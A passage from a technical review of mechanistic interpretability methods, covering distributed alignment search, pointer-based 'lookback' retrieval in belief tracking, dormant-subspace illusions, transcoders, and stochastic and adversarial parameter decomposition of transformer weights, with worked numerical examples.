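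To see what each head contributes, Ye and colleagues added its output to simple prompts such as "2=2, 3=?", where the model would normally answer 3. For an input $x$, one head raised the logit of $x+1$, a second lowered the logit of $x$, a third lowered the logit of $x-1$, and a fourth raised the logits of all digits above $x$. Adding the outputs of nine heads (the original six and three with weaker effects) produced the full "+1" function. A search that kept only the most important direction would probably recover only one of these pieces.

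Other tasks, including shifting letters along the alphabet and adding in base 8, use the same heads. Gemma can pick up a fixed shift from examples, but the base 8 task shows that it has trouble learning when to apply it. In base 10, 25 + 16 is 41, but in base 8 it is 43, so a model that adds in base 10 has to raise the last digit by 2. On sums like this, Gemma made the right correction in only 14 of 100 prompts and no correction in 83. It also changed 7 of 100 answers that needed no correction.

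Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit doesn't fully meet the tests of faithfulness and completeness. They also patched whole head outputs, so their results don't show which directions within those outputs carry the "+1".

### Distributed alignment search

The difference between two activations includes everything that changed between the inputs. To isolate a single variable, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS):

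1. State a procedure for the task, including its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions each variable may occupy. Start from any rotation of that layer's activation space, and assign some of the rotated axes to each variable.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input. On the base run, replace the coordinates for one variable with those from the source run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
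4. Work out what the procedure gives if the same variable takes its value from the source. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's output match, without changing the network's weights.

If the columns of $Q$ are the rotated axes assigned to the variable, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + QQ^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the procedure agree. It is the third test of an algorithmic circuit, applied to many pairs of inputs.

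Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a tiny network that computes "$p$ and $q$". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 for false and 1 for true, and its two neurons hold the inputs turned by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

It answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. If the base input is $(0, 1)$ and the source is $(1, 1)$, replacing the base's value of $p$ with the source's gives the procedure two true inputs, so it answers "true".

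The neurons are at $(-0.34, 0.94)$ for the base and $(0.60, 1.28)$ for the source. Replacing only the base's first neuron with the source's gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which sums to 1.54, so the network answers "false". Undoing the rotation recovers the inputs, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's then gives $(1, 1)$, which rotates back to $(0.60, 1.28)$ and sums to 1.88, so the network answers "true". Someone who tested only single neurons would therefore have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't implement the procedure.

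In a larger test, they trained a network on four objects to say whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, which is true when both pairs match or neither does. DAS aligned the first layer with a procedure that first computes the two inner equalities, reaching an accuracy of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons found no alignment better than 0.60, where chance is 0.50. These scores are the best of three training runs and come from the same data that DAS trained on, so they may be somewhat too high.

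Even a perfect match doesn't show that the network has computed the variable. Geiger and colleagues tested this by trying to split the subspace for "$w = x$" into parts that store the individual objects. Accuracy was near chance, which suggests that the network stores the relation itself. They then applied DAS to BERT on a task where the answer depends on whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". DAS again found a subspace that matched the proposed variable perfectly, but this subspace split almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into the identities of the two words. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the test succeeds even if the model computes the relation only later.

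The original method needs a manual search for the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with a learned mask, but someone still has to propose the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because it starts from an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

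*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests a procedure with several dependent steps in large language models. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

The proposed procedure gives every character, object and drink a label for its order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second drink. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, the model then retrieves information twice:

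1. The position of "coffee" holds copies of the labels "second character" and "second object", which serve as an address. The final token holds the same two labels as a pointer, taken from the question. Matching the pointer to the address retrieves a payload, the label "second drink".
2. This label becomes a new pointer. It matches the address "second drink" at the position of "coffee", and the payload is now the word itself.

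Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The pointer enters a head's query, the address enters its key, and the payload enters its value. An induction head also finds a position by matching, but its query can use the current token directly. In a lookback, the model first has to copy the same label into both the pointer and the address.

To test the second retrieval in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they paired a story whose answer was "coffee" with another that had the characters and objects in the opposite order and different drinks. In the other story, the answer was the first drink, "tea". They then copied the vector at the final token from the other story into the original:

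| Where they patched | Answer | What the vector appears to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 34 to 52 | "beer" | The pointer "first drink" |
| After layer 56 | "tea" | The word itself |

The model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer to both questions. If the patched vector had already contained the word "tea", the model should have answered "tea". A pointer to the first drink explains the answer "beer", so this result is much stronger evidence for a pointer than a drop in accuracy would be.

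The source of the labels was harder to find. Swapping the order labels at the characters' and objects' own positions didn't reliably change the answer. This is consistent with the procedure, because the pointer and address change together and still match. When Prakash and colleagues also held the activations at the drinks' positions fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink.

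In other stories, a sentence states that one character can see the other's actions. Patching this sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching the later tokens in layers after 31. In between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both did. This would be expected if the model were matching an address in the sentence to a pointer at a later token. The payload's contents in this case are still uncertain.

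Prakash and colleagues also looked for the subspaces that hold these variables. They applied SVD to activations from 500 examples and trained a mask to select singular directions, rather than using DAS. For the pointer and payload in the table, patching only the selected subspace worked as well as patching the whole vector. They tested subspaces only in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but patching whole vectors gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

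The subspaces didn't carry over to another set of stories, although the variables appeared in similar layers, so the subspaces may be specific to one kind of prompt. The study has stronger evidence for which tokens and layers store the variables than for which heads connect them. To find heads for the second retrieval, Prakash and colleagues measured which heads' weights overlap with the subspaces, but they didn't test those heads by intervention.

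### Dormant paths

Training a subspace to change the output can create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this effect using two directions. The inputs change the activation along the first direction, but later layers don't respond to it. Later layers can respond to the second, which is dormant because the inputs don't change the activation along it.

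Suppose the first coordinate is the one that nothing reads and the second is the dormant one. The source activation is $(1, 0)$ and the base is $(-1, 0)$. Patching the whole activation changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays the same. Now patch along $v = (0.71, 0.71)$, halfway between the two. The projections onto $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + 1.41\,(0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)$$

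The dormant coordinate is now 1, a value it doesn't have on either input, and the output changes. DAS would favour $v$ even though the network doesn't use $v$ to pass on the variable.

This problem can easily arise in MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one such MLP that seemed to encode the position of a name in the IOI task, although the MLP contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the same information, and further experiments supported its role. They argue that residual-stream patches are less prone to the problem.

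Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). One difficulty is that a direction can have a component that doesn't affect the output and still be the one the network uses. If the source were $(1, 1)$ and the base $(-1, -1)$, the variable would lie along $v$, and patching along $v$ would have the same effect as patching the whole activation. Removing the first coordinate from $v$ distinguishes this case from the dormant one, because patching along the remaining direction, $(0, 1)$, changes the output only in this case.

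Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general check, which is to compare every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. If $\Delta$ is the change in the activation and $w$ the gradient of the output measure, patching along a unit direction $d$ has an effect of approximately

$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects of orthogonal directions add up to the effect of the whole patch. In the dormant example, $\Delta = (2, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, so $v$ has an effect of 1, the orthogonal direction has an effect of −1, and the whole patch has no effect. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole patch only if the rest of the patch has an opposing effect, and such a direction isn't necessarily a cleaner representation of the variable.

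This happens often. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score from patching the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to training that keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained DAS to match the total effect of changing the input, and changed nothing else, most of the excess disappeared at the last state before the output. The lookback results seem sound by this standard, because the whole-vector patches produced the same answers as the subspace patches.

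### Flexible maps

DAS normally uses a rotation, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method with any learnable invertible function. Sutter and colleagues (2025) objected that a sufficiently flexible function can match a network to almost any procedure.

A non-linear function can itself compute a relation that the network hasn't computed. Suppose a layer holds only the objects $w$ and $x$, and the network hasn't yet compared them. The function could check whether they match and put the answer in its first coordinate. Swapping that coordinate and mapping back would give a new pair of objects with the desired relation. The rest of the network would then process this pair correctly, so the layer would seem to have stored "$w = x$".

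A rotation can't make this comparison, so its success is better evidence that the network made it. This is a good reason to keep the map linear, even though a linear map may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated form.

Linear maps aren't completely reliable either. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS gained no accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layers were far larger than the 16-dimensional input. Tanyel and Ayvaz also quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that a linear map can sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests the map has learned some of the task.

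A 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional residual stream has $64 \times 704 = 45{,}056$ free parameters, enough to overfit a small training set. A convincing result therefore needs to hold on inputs the search didn't use, and the same search should score much lower on an untrained network of the same size.

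## Learned parts: dictionary features and rank-one pieces of the weights

SVD determines a matrix's directions without regard to how the model uses them, and DAS can only find variables that someone has proposed. Other methods learn a model's parts through training, with fewer assumptions about what those parts do. This could help when a matrix has more functions than singular directions, or when a model spreads one function over several heads.

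### Functions spread over several heads

An attention layer can carry out more functions than it has heads by using the same heads in different combinations. Researchers call this attention superposition. Suppose a layer with two heads has to complete "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and "keep … on track". From "in", only head 1 attends to "keep", and from "at", only head 2 does. From "on", each head puts half its attention on "keep" and the rest on tokens from which it copies nothing. The heads then add these logits:

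| | mind | bay | track |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "in" (head 1) | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| After "at" (head 2) | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| After "on" (half of each) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

After "on", head 1 alone would favour "mind" and head 2 alone would favour "bay"; only their sum favours "track". Describing each head separately would therefore identify no head responsible for "keep … on track", and an SVD of each head's OV matrix would have no direction for it either.

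### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, trained to match the MLP's output while keeping most of its own units at zero on any given input. It usually has many more units than the MLP has neurons. Each unit, or feature, reads along one direction and writes along another. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to several layers.

Researchers at Anthropic (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a prompt affect each other and the output. They based their account of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku on such a graph. They held the attention weights at their values on the prompt to keep these effects linear.

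A graph built with fixed attention weights does not show how those weights are computed. For an induction circuit, the graph would include the route from the earlier B through the induction head's OV matrix to the logit of B. It would omit the previous-token head's record that A came before B, because this record affects the logit only through the attention weights. Graphs of this kind can therefore show V-composition but not Q- or K-composition.

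Kamath and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, extended the graphs to attention scores. If the vector at position $i$ is a sum of feature directions $d_a$ with strengths $f_a(i)$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b$$

In an induction head, the large terms should pair a feature for "this token is A" at the query with one for "the previous token was A" at the key. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objects that this approach misses functions that a layer spreads over several heads. It also objects to transcoders in general, because a transcoder is a different kind of network from the MLP it replaces and could reproduce the MLP's output through a different computation.

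### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids a substitute network by splitting the model's own weights. The first version was expensive because each part was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* made the method cheaper by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^\top$$

Here $V_c$ is the read direction and $U_c$ the write direction. Unlike in an SVD, there can be more subcomponents than the matrix's rank. Take a matrix that squeezes three inputs into two dimensions:

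$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has rank 2, so an SVD gives two rank-one pieces, each of which mixes at least two of the inputs. Splitting the matrix by columns instead gives three rank-one pieces, one for each input. If only one input is active at a time, the model needs only one of these pieces.

To find such pieces, the method trains small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$ on each input. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent, and 0 means that removing all or part of it should make no difference. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

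$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength. If $g_c = 0.25$ and $r_c = 0.4$, the mask is 0.55.

Three goals guide the training:

1. The subcomponents should add up to the original matrix.
2. The masked model's output should match the original model's.
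3. The importances should be as small as possible. The penalty is the sum of $|g_c|^p$ for some positive $p$.

The random strengths prevent the pieces from acting as a lookup table. Such a table would have one piece for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is marked as unimportant on all others. If training deleted the unimportant pieces, the table would score perfectly without explaining anything about the network. With random strengths, the pieces for other texts are partly on and ruin the output.

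Partial removal also exposes subcomponents that cancel. If one adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, but deleting only one shifts it by 3. The method should therefore count both as important.

### A toy induction circuit

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, none of which was a transformer. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the method to an induction circuit. They trained a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer on sequences in which a marker appears twice, once among random tokens and once at the end. The model has to output the token that followed the first marker, which we call $m$.

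Christensen and Smith also added a small attention layer so that the predicted importance can depend on the rest of the sequence. The earlier networks predicted importance from one position at a time, so they gave two identical vectors the same importance even if a later token attended to only one of them.

| Matrix | Position where the model mainly needs it | Subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | $m$ | 1 |
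| First-layer key | First marker | 1 |
| First-layer value | First marker | 1 |
| Second-layer query | Final marker | 1 |
| Second-layer key | $m$ | 1 |
| Second-layer value | $m$ | 11 |

This is the expected two-step circuit. The first head uses position to attend to the marker. When Christensen and Smith left the positional information out of $m$'s query, $m$'s attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

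The second-layer value needs about five subcomponents at a time, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The query and key need only one each, presumably because the token to match is always the marker. The toy model therefore doesn't test whether the method can recover the wide key channel that induction in ordinary text probably needs.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. They found subcomponents in the first MLP whose removal made the model much less likely to name the right sport. But they warn that with so little text, training can turn the spare subcomponents into a smaller circuit that the original model doesn't contain. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time.

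### Why an adversary is a stricter test

Random masks test typical combinations of ablations, so they can miss one that changes the output much more. Suppose 100 subcomponents are marked as unimportant. When fully on, half of them each add 0.1 to a logit and the other half each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.3, because most of the effects cancel. An adversarial mask that keeps the 50 positive ones and removes the 50 negative ones changes it by 5.

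*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper led by researchers at Goodfire, introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which trains against both kinds of mask. The adversary chooses the numbers $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make the masked model's output as wrong as possible. The researchers found that without this step, an adversary could later pick masks that made the output worse than random.

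An unrestricted adversary would be too strict. The 100 small effects in the example could just be interference between unrelated functions that share the same dimensions, and few people would call them all part of the circuit. In evaluation, the adversary therefore must use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, which makes it hard to exploit accidents in a single text. In training, it keeps its masks from one batch to the next and adjusts them slightly each time.

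VPD also penalizes subcomponents that are often important. The researchers had noticed that some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of the input's projection onto the read direction. If a subcomponent is fully important $n$ times in a batch, the new penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. This expression is about 9,970 for one subcomponent used 1,000 times, but about 8,970 in total for two used 500 times each, so the penalty favors separating the jobs.

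### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The researchers used VPD to split the 24 attention and MLP matrices of their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use after training, and each token required 205 of them on average. The matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so VPD used fewer pieces overall than an SVD would give, even though it allows more.

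The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents left on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had reached the same loss.

| What is left on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

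The subcomponents marked as unimportant therefore still contribute to the model's predictions. The decomposition is also only partly robust. After 20 steps of optimisation, the adversary's masks produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model. After 160 steps it was 25, far worse than the roughly 8 that guessing uniformly among all tokens would give. The researchers don't know how much robustness an explanation needs, but they expect better training could provide more.

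### Attention without separate heads

VPD splits the query matrix of a whole layer, so all heads share a subcomponent's read direction, and its write direction has a section for each head. The score in head $h$ then becomes a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

$$s_{ij}^h = \sum_{c,c'} \big(V_c^Q \cdot x_i\big)\,\Big[(U_c^{Q,h})^\top R_{i-j}\; U_{c'}^{K,h}\Big]\,\big(V_{c'}^K \cdot x_j\big)$$

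The matrix $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation that rotary position embeddings apply for the distance between the two tokens. The term in square brackets shows how strongly a pair interacts in each head at each distance.

In the second layer, the model needs one query subcomponent on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. In several heads, their interaction is strongest at short distances and becomes weak or negative further away. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend to them, while removing other query subcomponents had no clear effect. This is good evidence that the layer distributes previous-token behaviour across heads. A search for a single previous-token head would have found only the strongest of these heads, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

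The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation and brackets, mostly at longer distances. A different query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". This subcomponent needs a matching key, so it usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier. The match is imprecise, and a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

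These examples all come from the layer whose decomposition looks least reliable. It has only 848 subcomponents in use, while the other layers have between 1,943 and 3,709, and the researchers suspect that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological". The ablation shows that the previous-token pair is real, but the layer may still contain functions that VPD failed to separate.

### Two circuits made of subcomponents

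To isolate a circuit for one prediction, the researchers keep the subcomponents fixed and train new importances on a single prompt. They then connect the remaining subcomponents with edges. If $a_c$ is the input's projection onto a subcomponent's read direction, the edge from an earlier subcomponent $c'$ to a later one $c$ has the strength

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\; a_{c'}\; g_{c'}$$

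They block the gradient through all other subcomponents, so each edge measures only a direct effect.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the circuit behind this prediction twice, once with random and adversarial masks and once using only the importances as masks:

| Method | Subcomponents | Probability of "her" with importances as masks | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
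|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents can be read simply as two paths. One path detects that "princess" is female in the first MLP, and attention in the last layer carries this information to the position of "lost". The other path detects the verb "lost" in the third MLP and promotes pronouns. The first path also matters in the full model, where removing its last subcomponent changes the top prediction to "his".

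But the small circuit gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, because it leaves out whatever supports other words. It therefore explains how the model could produce "her" but not why the model gives it a probability of only 59%. An ordinary faithfulness test could easily miss this. The 150-subcomponent circuit is a better account, but it has the same problem when only its own subcomponents are on, and the researchers traced only its strongest paths. The adversary in this test also took only four steps, so a stronger one might find further gaps.

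The second example involves two attention layers in sequence. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. In the circuit, attention in the second layer brings information about "<" to the position of "v", partly through the previous-token pair. This information appears to enter a third-layer query used to find an opening bracket and retrieve its type. That would be Q-composition between subcomponents that span several heads.

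Ablations in the full model confirm that both layers matter. Removing the circuit's second-layer attention outputs at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015, and removing the third-layer ones lowered it to 0.02. The third-layer ablation also raised the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still assigned substantial probability to a closing bracket, but to the wrong kind. The evidence for the link between the layers is weaker because it comes from gradients. One could test this link by patching what the second layer's subcomponents contribute to the third layer's query while leaving their other effects unchanged.

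A lenient test can also hide a step in this circuit. With only the circuit's important subcomponents on, removing the second layer's attention outputs left the probability of ">" at about 1.000. With adversarial masks, the same removal lowered it to 0.021, in line with the ablation of the full model. A researcher who used only the first test would have concluded that the circuit needs one attention layer instead of two.

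### Comparison with transcoders, and an edit by hand

The researchers compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD increased the model's loss less, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or parameters. However, they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer. When they trained and tested both methods on a range of matching objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, although its performance depended less on being tested on the same objective it was trained on.

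VPD has a clearer advantage in avoiding feature splitting, where a larger transcoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In decompositions with half to four times the original number of subcomponents, 6,500 to 7,000 were in use, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

A subcomponent's read and write directions also let researchers edit the model by hand. The researchers found a subcomponent in the third MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its write direction to promote the letter "o" so the model would produce surprised faces. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between making the change and preserving other predictions. Fine-tuning on 10 examples disturbed predictions on unrelated text more than the manual edit did.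 The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case. It also involves a single subcomponent rather than a multi-step circuit.

### When the parts interact

An attribution graph measures how much the parts of a model influence each other on one prompt, but it doesn't give the rule by which they combine. This matters most for algorithmic circuits. In modular addition, one subcomponent could read $\cos(w_k a)$ and another $\cos(w_k b)$, and the MLP's neurons could multiply the two values. The gradient of the product with respect to the first value equals the second value, so if the second value is 0.8 on one prompt and −0.8 on another, the gradient changes from 0.8 to −0.8. The graphs for those prompts would show different edge weights, but neither would show that the values are multiplied.

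The paper's appendix makes a start on this problem by measuring how much two subcomponents of an MLP's input matrix interact. The measure multiplies two overlaps:

$$I_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_i |U_{i,c}|\,|U_{i,c'}|}{\sum_i U_{i,c}^2} \times \frac{\sum_x |g_c a_c|\,|g_{c'} a_{c'}|}{\sum_x (g_c a_c)^2}$$

The first factor is large if both subcomponents feed the same neurons $i$, and the second is large if the model needs both at the same tokens $x$. For example, if one subcomponent writes $(2, 0)$ to two neurons and the other writes $(1, 3)$, the first factor is $2/4 = 0.5$. If the first subcomponent is equally active at two tokens and the other matches it at only one, the second factor is also 0.5, so the interaction is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

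In the first MLP, most interaction values were far below 1, which is a subcomponent's value with itself. Many of the large values were within groups of subcomponents that the model tends to use together, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. The researchers argue that training should discourage interactions between unrelated functions because the functions would interfere with each other. Having fewer of these interactions would make a model easier to divide into separate circuits, but the interactions inside an algorithmic circuit may be the computation itself. The measure also doesn't show how much an interaction affects the output.

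A related limitation is that VPD groups subcomponents into larger parts when the model needs them at the same token, but an induction head's query and key work at different tokens. VPD could therefore find all the pieces of an induction circuit without grouping them. Beyond examples such as the bracket circuit, the researchers haven't yet studied in detail how subcomponents combine across attention layers.

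### Training models to have small circuits

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. OpenAI researchers (2025) trained transformers with most weights held at zero, so that each neuron and attention channel had only a few connections. They then removed every part that a given task didn't need.

One of their tasks was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output in its key to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's output in its value to copy the type of mark. This complete circuit uses both K- and V-composition and is small enough that a person can read every connection.

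That clarity comes from the training, so the circuit describes the sparse model and may not describe an ordinary model that does the same task. Sheng and Fu found only weak evidence that sparse and ordinary models share circuitry, which is a reason for caution in generalizing from one to the other. Sparse models also take a lot of compute to train for the performance they reach, whereas parameter decomposition can start from an existing model.

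## What a direction-based method would need

Each direction-based method misses something that at least one known circuit depends on. Together, these gaps suggest seven requirements for a method that could isolate a multi-step circuit:

1. It should describe attention with pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key.
2. It should follow a signal through several layers and token positions.
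3. It should allow a variable to occupy a subspace or a curve.
4. It should select the directions that matter on each input.
5. It should explain how MLPs and softmax multiply values and apply thresholds.
6. It should intervene on several parts at once, so that redundant parts can't hide each other.
7. It should test an intermediate variable by swapping its value, as well as checking the final output.

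The list is a synthesis of the evidence so far, not an established standard. A simple circuit may need only one or two of its seven items.

### Pairs and chains

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

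The comparison happens in attention heads called boundary heads. The current token holds the character count, and each earlier newline token holds the width of the line it ends. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count, so the head attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. A search for one direction that counts and widths share would miss this link. Knowing only what the head reads from its keys isn't enough either, because a width of 50 should attract attention at a count of 45 but not at 20.

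The boundary heads also depend on earlier steps. Five heads in the first layer combine token lengths into a rough count, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Adding heads from the second layer raises the $R^2$ to 0.97. Much later, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. A method limited to the final position would miss how the newline tokens got their widths. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried to find the circuit with probes and patching, partly because they didn't expect the model to store the width only at newlines.

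### Subspaces and curves

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration that language models use variables with more than one dimension. The paper calls a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, but the coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0.

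In "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear", Engels et al. found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as points on circles. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. At the day's token, they moved the activation's two coordinates in the circle's plane to the point for another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the logits towards the new answer almost as much as patching the whole activation did.

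The models can therefore read the day from the circle, but they don't necessarily add by moving around it. Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle in Llama-3.1-8B at the final token, where the model combines the day with the number of days to add. The MLP in layer 18 does the adding, but the circle for the answer appears at that token only in layers 22 to 25.

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a more complicated curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one direction isn't enough, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

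The first is that attention multiplies. If the count $c$ and the width $w$ each lay along one direction, their contribution to the score would be proportional to $cw$. It would be higher for 45 characters in a 100-character line than in a 50-character line, although only the second is nearly full. If each character instead adds an angle $\varphi$ on a circle, the head can rotate one vector before comparing it with the other:

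$$\text{score} \propto \cos\big(\varphi\,(w - c - \varepsilon)\big)$$

This peaks when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. But the argument isn't decisive, because a head that also reads a constant could compute $c - w$, which rises steadily as the line fills.

The second reason, resolution, is more convincing. If 150 counts are evenly spaced along a line from the origin, the longest vector must be 150 times as long as the shortest. Shrinking the whole range would leave neighbouring counts too close to tell apart. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths. A single circle would still be too coarse, because at 2 degrees per character, moving one character from the peak lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.9994. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more and separate neighbouring counts.

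A fitted curve can also suggest structure that the model doesn't represent. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday's vector towards the previous or next day, and concluded that the circle reflects continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

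The circle therefore seems to hold seven separate states. Representing them still requires a plane, but the points between them may not represent anything, so a swap should use values from real prompts.

### Context, interactions and redundancy

Some directions matter only in unusual contexts. Several of the heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for counting normally attend from one newline to the previous one. In code diffs, they attend instead to "@@", a marker after which it makes sense to restart the count. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into an ordinary sentence without changing the line length, the heads attended to it there too, which disrupted line-break prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. A list of directions based on prose alone would omit whatever detects "@@", while one based on all text would include many directions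 that do nothing on a given prompt.

Even the right directions don't determine what a circuit computes. Each of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found reads the residual stream $h$ along two directions, $g$ and $u$, and has the activation

$$\text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. On questions about dates and times, roughly 17 of the neurons use one direction for the starting point and the other for the amount to add. In one neuron, $g$ responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and $u$ responds when the amount is one more than a multiple of five. If the start is 15:00 and the amount is six hours, both respond. If the start is 14:00 instead, the first factor should be small, so the amount has little effect. As with modular addition, an attribution graph wouldn't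 show this multiplication.

Softmax causes a similar problem. In the earlier induction example, with ten positions and a matching score of 6, B's position receives a weight of 0.98, compared with 0.1 when the score is 0. A direction that supplied only half the score would raise the weight from 0.1 to 0.69, two-thirds of the full increase. The credit each half gets therefore depends on which one we add first.

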